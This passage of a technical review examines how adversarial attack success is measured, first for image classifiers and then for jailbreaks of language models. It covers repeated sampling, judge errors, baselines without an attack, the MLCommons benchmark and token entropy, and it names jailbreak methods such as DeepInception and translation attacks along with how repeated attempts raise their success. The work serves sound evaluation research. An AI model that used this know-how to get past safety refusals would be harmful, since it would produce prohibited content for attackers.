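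Images transferred from the ordinary network fooled the other network more than 90% of the time, but the entropy of those mistakes still needs to be measured. If it stayed high, the network would really be less confident when it is wrong. If it fell to the ordinary network's level, the stalled attack would be the better explanation. The comparison would also need entropy on clean images and a correction for logit scale. On the present evidence, the failure of PGD explains the 55.8%, but it is unclear whether it also explains all of the extra entropy.

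Label smoothing offers a precedent, as it trains the network to give the correct label somewhat less than full probability, which tends to raise entropy. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), label smoothing alone made a network nearly as robust to 10-step PGD as adversarial training did, and a very small amount of it raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later found this robustness incomplete, since attackers could break it with larger steps, restarts and different starting points. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also links label smoothing to gradient masking.

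A low success rate may come from a failed search whether prediction entropy is high or low. *SOAR* (2020) describes a low-entropy case, in which networks trained with a penalty meant to improve robustness were almost 100% confident in their predictions. Their loss was so flat that PGD had no direction to follow, but black-box attacks still worked.

Zou and colleagues' result for combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training holds up better. On CIFAR-10, the combined network kept 36.3% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone. On adversarial images transferred from the ordinary network, it kept 30.9%, compared with 9.5%. On CIFAR-100, the advantage under Auto-PGD disappeared, with 18.0% accuracy compared with 19.0%.

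### Combinations of success, size and entropy

The table below lists the eight combinations of high and low values. When success is high, size and entropy refer to the successful examples. When success is low, there are few successful examples to average, so size means the budget the attacker tried and entropy refers to the failed attempts. "High" and "low" have no fixed thresholds, but the same network's entropy on clean images is a sensible reference point for entropy.

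| Success | Size | Entropy | What it suggests | Measurement that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | Low | An efficient attack with confident mistakes, or a network with very large logits | The logit margin, compared with the network's margins on clean images |
| High | Small | High | An attack that stops at the decision boundary, as DeepFool does | The logit margin, then the share of examples that survive rounding or noise |
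| High | Large | Low | An attack that used its whole budget and went far past the boundary | The minimum perturbation, from repeated runs at smaller budgets |
| High | Large | High | A network with no clear answer, as under FGSM in Wei and colleagues' tests, or an image whose true label is in doubt | Labels from human viewers, then an iterative attack at smaller budgets |
| Low | Small | Low | A budget too small to matter, or a loss too flat for gradient attacks | A larger budget, and a black-box attack at the original one |
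| Low | Small | High | Many images close to the boundary, or a network that is unsure even without an attack | Clean entropy, and the correct class's lead over the best wrong class |
| Low | Large | Low | A hard target, such as 0 for JSMA on images of a 1, a robust network or masked gradients | The untargeted success rate, and the success of examples transferred from another network |
| Low | Large | High | A stalled attack, or a robust network that is unsure of its answers | A different attack with the same norm and budget, then entropy over its successes |

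## The three metrics applied to language models

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to draw out an answer that a language model would normally refuse to give. Researchers report attack success rates for jailbreaks too, but success is harder to measure than with an image classifier, whose label a program can compare with the true one. To decide whether a language model's text counts as a success, researchers may use a human judge, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

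Perturbation size has no real counterpart for language models. For images, a small norm helps ensure that the true label stays the same. A jailbreak can reword a request completely without changing what the attacker wants, so the number of altered words is a poor measure of whether the request is still the same. The judge has to check whether the model's answer serves the original request.

For language models, the attacker's budget becomes the number of attempts. These models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a prohibited answer on the next.

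### How attempts change the rate

Suppose a researcher sends each of five requests to a model ten times, and the attack succeeds 10, 5, 1, 0 and 0 times. The success rate per response is 16/50, or 32%. The share of requests with at least one success is 3/5, or 60%. The share of requests on which the attack succeeds every time is 1/5, or 20%. A paper could report any of these as the attack success rate.

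If a request has a probability p of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

probability of success on all K attempts = p^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is about 95%, even though the model and the prompt stay the same.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and applying it to a whole set with an average p can give a badly wrong result. If half of the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is 1%, but 300 attempts at each request succeed on only about 50% of the requests.

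*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) criticises a published comparison that mixed two of these rates. One attack on a Llama 2 model scored 89% using 392 responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The other attack scored 31% with a single response per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which attack is more effective.

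Another experiment tested how the model's generation settings affect the success rate, using 100 requests and 49 responses per request at each of 49 settings. The success rate per response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average per response can't show this increase. If a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, only 20% of requests will have at least one success after 49 attempts. If every request has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them will.

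Temperature therefore matters more here than for an image classifier, whose predicted label stays the same at any temperature.

Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two published attacks on the model Vicuna-7B with 50 requests:

| Attack | Original limit on responses | Success rate | New limit | Success rate |
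|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 25 | 64% | 5 | 16% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 32% | 5 | 66% |

The new limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not fully explain its decline. Attacks under the same limit can also require different amounts of computation, since rewriting needs extra calls to a model.

DeepInception's success rate rose less than the formula predicts for equally difficult requests. If each response had a 32% chance of success on every request, at least one of five responses would succeed for 85% of requests. The measured 66% suggests that some requests are much harder than others, although a single run on 50 requests is only rough evidence. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, as researchers plot success against perturbation size for images.

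### Judges and their errors

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models and compared three ways of judging the responses. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score. The third method uses the language model Qwen3-30B to judge, by written criteria, whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

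| Judge | Translation-based attack | DeepInception | Mean of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 96.0% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 62.7% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.7% | 37.3% | 26.8% |

The translation-based attack ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under Qwen3-30B. When the researchers read 50 of its responses from Vicuna, 31 were only the request translated back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't answer the request.

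Neither of the other two judges is consistently stricter. Compared with Qwen3-30B, the classifier gave the translation-based attack a far higher success rate and DeepInception a far lower one. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check Qwen3-30B's verdicts against independent human labels, so its lower average isn't necessarily more accurate.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors bias the rate. Let α be the true success rate per response, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

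TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes for the first model, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference.

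Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

Repeated attempts magnify the effect of false positives. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge mislabels 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, it would report at least one success in 50 attempts for 39.5% of requests, even if every attempt had failed. Researchers therefore need to test a judge on the whole procedure, including the number of responses it will score per request.

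### Success that has to repeat

An attacker who needs only one prohibited answer can ignore failed attempts, but a researcher may want to know whether a success was a fluke. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak prompt as successful only if the judge gives a verdict of "harmful" in all k evaluations. They tested four attacks on five models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the judge model Llama Guard.

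Using ten evaluations instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge compared. One attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks still ranked in the same order under the stricter rule.

The decline disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, a setting that makes its verdicts repeatable. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the judge's randomness caused the whole decline. This weakens their broader claim that jailbreak prompts don't work consistently, because the experiment seems to measure how consistent the judge's verdicts are. Testing the prompts would require a new response from the attacked model for each evaluation. Some of those responses would probably be refusals, so the rate would fall even with a perfectly consistent judge.

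The sample size is also unclear. The main text mentions a set of 10 prompts, but the appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts with five runs each. If 10 is correct, those intervals are about ten times too narrow.

Setting the attacked model's temperature to zero doesn't always make its responses repeatable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting. The exact-match rate between responses was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

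### Baselines without an attack

Some requests succeed without a jailbreak, just as a classifier mislabels some unaltered images. To measure how much an attack raises the success rate, researchers need a baseline from the unaltered requests, using the same judge and number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on the same model with about 50 attempts, and less than 60% for many others, but its baseline used only one response per request. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they cast doubt on how much the jailbreaks added.

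Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, unaltered requests never succeeded against Llama 2 7B under any of the three judges. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. An informal manual check gave about 42%, which suggests that many of the successes were real but that keyword matching greatly overestimated the rate.

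A high baseline can also mean that the requests weren't prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten test requests about political activities that were supposed to violate OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measure the resilience gap, which is the rate of unsafe responses under attack minus the baseline rate without one. They sent 264 requests to eight open-weight models, both unaltered and altered by each of 11 attacks. A judge made up of several language models then assessed whether each response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gave practical help. Overall, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

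Both rates are per response, so having about 11 attacked responses for each unaltered one doesn't inflate the gap between them. It would inflate the gap if the benchmark counted requests with at least one success.

The gap varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models which, given the overall average, implies a mean slightly below zero for the five larger ones. The estimate for the smaller models is uncertain, partly because the researchers had also used one of the three to develop the attacks. Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave unsafe responses less often with an attack than without one. These models may have detected the attacks or failed to interpret the altered requests, or the judge may have failed to interpret their responses.

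The baseline also changes which kinds of request look most vulnerable:

| Type of request | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Violent crimes had a lower unsafe rate under attack than sexual content, but the largest gap of any category. Each baseline comes from only 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models), and the 1.56% is three of them. For sexual content, sampling error in the baseline alone is nearly six points either way, so the negative gap could easily be due to chance.

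Judge error affects the gap differently from the separate rates. If the judge makes errors at the same rates with and without an attack, the formula above gives

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) · true gap

If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, and it marks a higher share of successes than of failures as successful, its errors shrink the expected gap between the conditions but can't reverse it. In practice, the error rates may differ, because responses to altered requests are often harder to judge.

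The MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of the responses that humans labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they labelled safe. These error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, so they can't be used to correct its results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones should flag at least 37.9% of all responses, but this one flagged only 18.65% under attack. The 859 human-labelled responses may have been unusually hard to judge.

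### Entropy of generated text

Prediction entropy has no established counterpart for jailbreaks. An image classifier gives a probability to every label, and those labels determine whether an attack succeeds. A language model instead gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Refusal and compliance can each be worded in many ways, and the model doesn't output a total probability for either.

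The simplest measure is the entropy of the response's first token, which *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses in a setting without attacks. The formula is the same as for prediction entropy, but the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the maximum for 100,000 tokens is 16.6 bits. If a model is equally likely to begin with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" and refuses in both cases, the first token has 1 bit of entropy even though the outcome is certain. Conversely, *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes successful jailbreaks whose responses begin with the same token as an ordinary refusal, so even complete certainty about that token wouldn't reveal the outcome.

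Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, average the entropy over all T tokens of a response:

H̄ = (1/T) Σ_t H(o_t | q, o_{<t})

Here q is the prompt, o_t is the token at position t, and o_{<t} is the response up to that point. On 1,000 jailbreak attempts, harmful responses had higher average entropy than safe ones on all four models tested:

| Model | Safe responses | Harmful responses |
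|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 1.02 |

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. Its statistics imply a large overlap between the entropies of safe and harmful responses. In an equal mixture of the two, the best single entropy threshold would correctly classify about 78% of responses for Llama 3.1 8B and 65% for Llama 3.2 3B.

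Shen and colleagues take the difference as a sign that models "know" when to refuse. But the type of text could also explain it, since refusals tend to follow a few set phrases, while a detailed answer can continue in many ways. High token entropy in a successful jailbreak therefore doesn't mean that the attack barely succeeded. Comparing harmful answers with harmless ones of similar length and style would help separate the effect of harmfulness from that of the type of text. *Furina* (2026) also reports higher token entropy alongside higher success rates for several attacks, and the type of text could explain that result too.

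Entropy can also describe how a model processes the prompt. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) calculated next-token entropy at each position in the prompt, using several layers of three models. The average entropy hardly distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. The trend in entropy across the prompt distinguished them better, especially in the middle layers. For harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma. The researchers didn't check whether any prompt produced a prohibited answer, so their result can't show how well an attack works.

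Answer-level measures compare whole responses. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) sends a model 25 altered versions of each prompt, sorts the responses by outcome and calculates the entropy of the outcomes. The median entropy was zero for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which suggests very stable refusals, but GPT-4o failed to refuse at least one of the 25 versions for 27.7% of the original prompts. If the only possible outcomes are success and refusal, one success in 25 gives an entropy of 0.24 bits, while 25 successes give zero, the same as 25 refusals.

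Sending one prompt many times and calculating the entropy of the judge's verdicts would give a closer equivalent to a classifier's prediction entropy. With only two possible verdicts, this entropy depends entirely on the success rate per response and is less informative than that rate, because success rates of 1% and 99% both give 0.08 bits. The judge's errors also affect it. A model with low entropy can still be unsafe, because even a 1% success rate per response is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.
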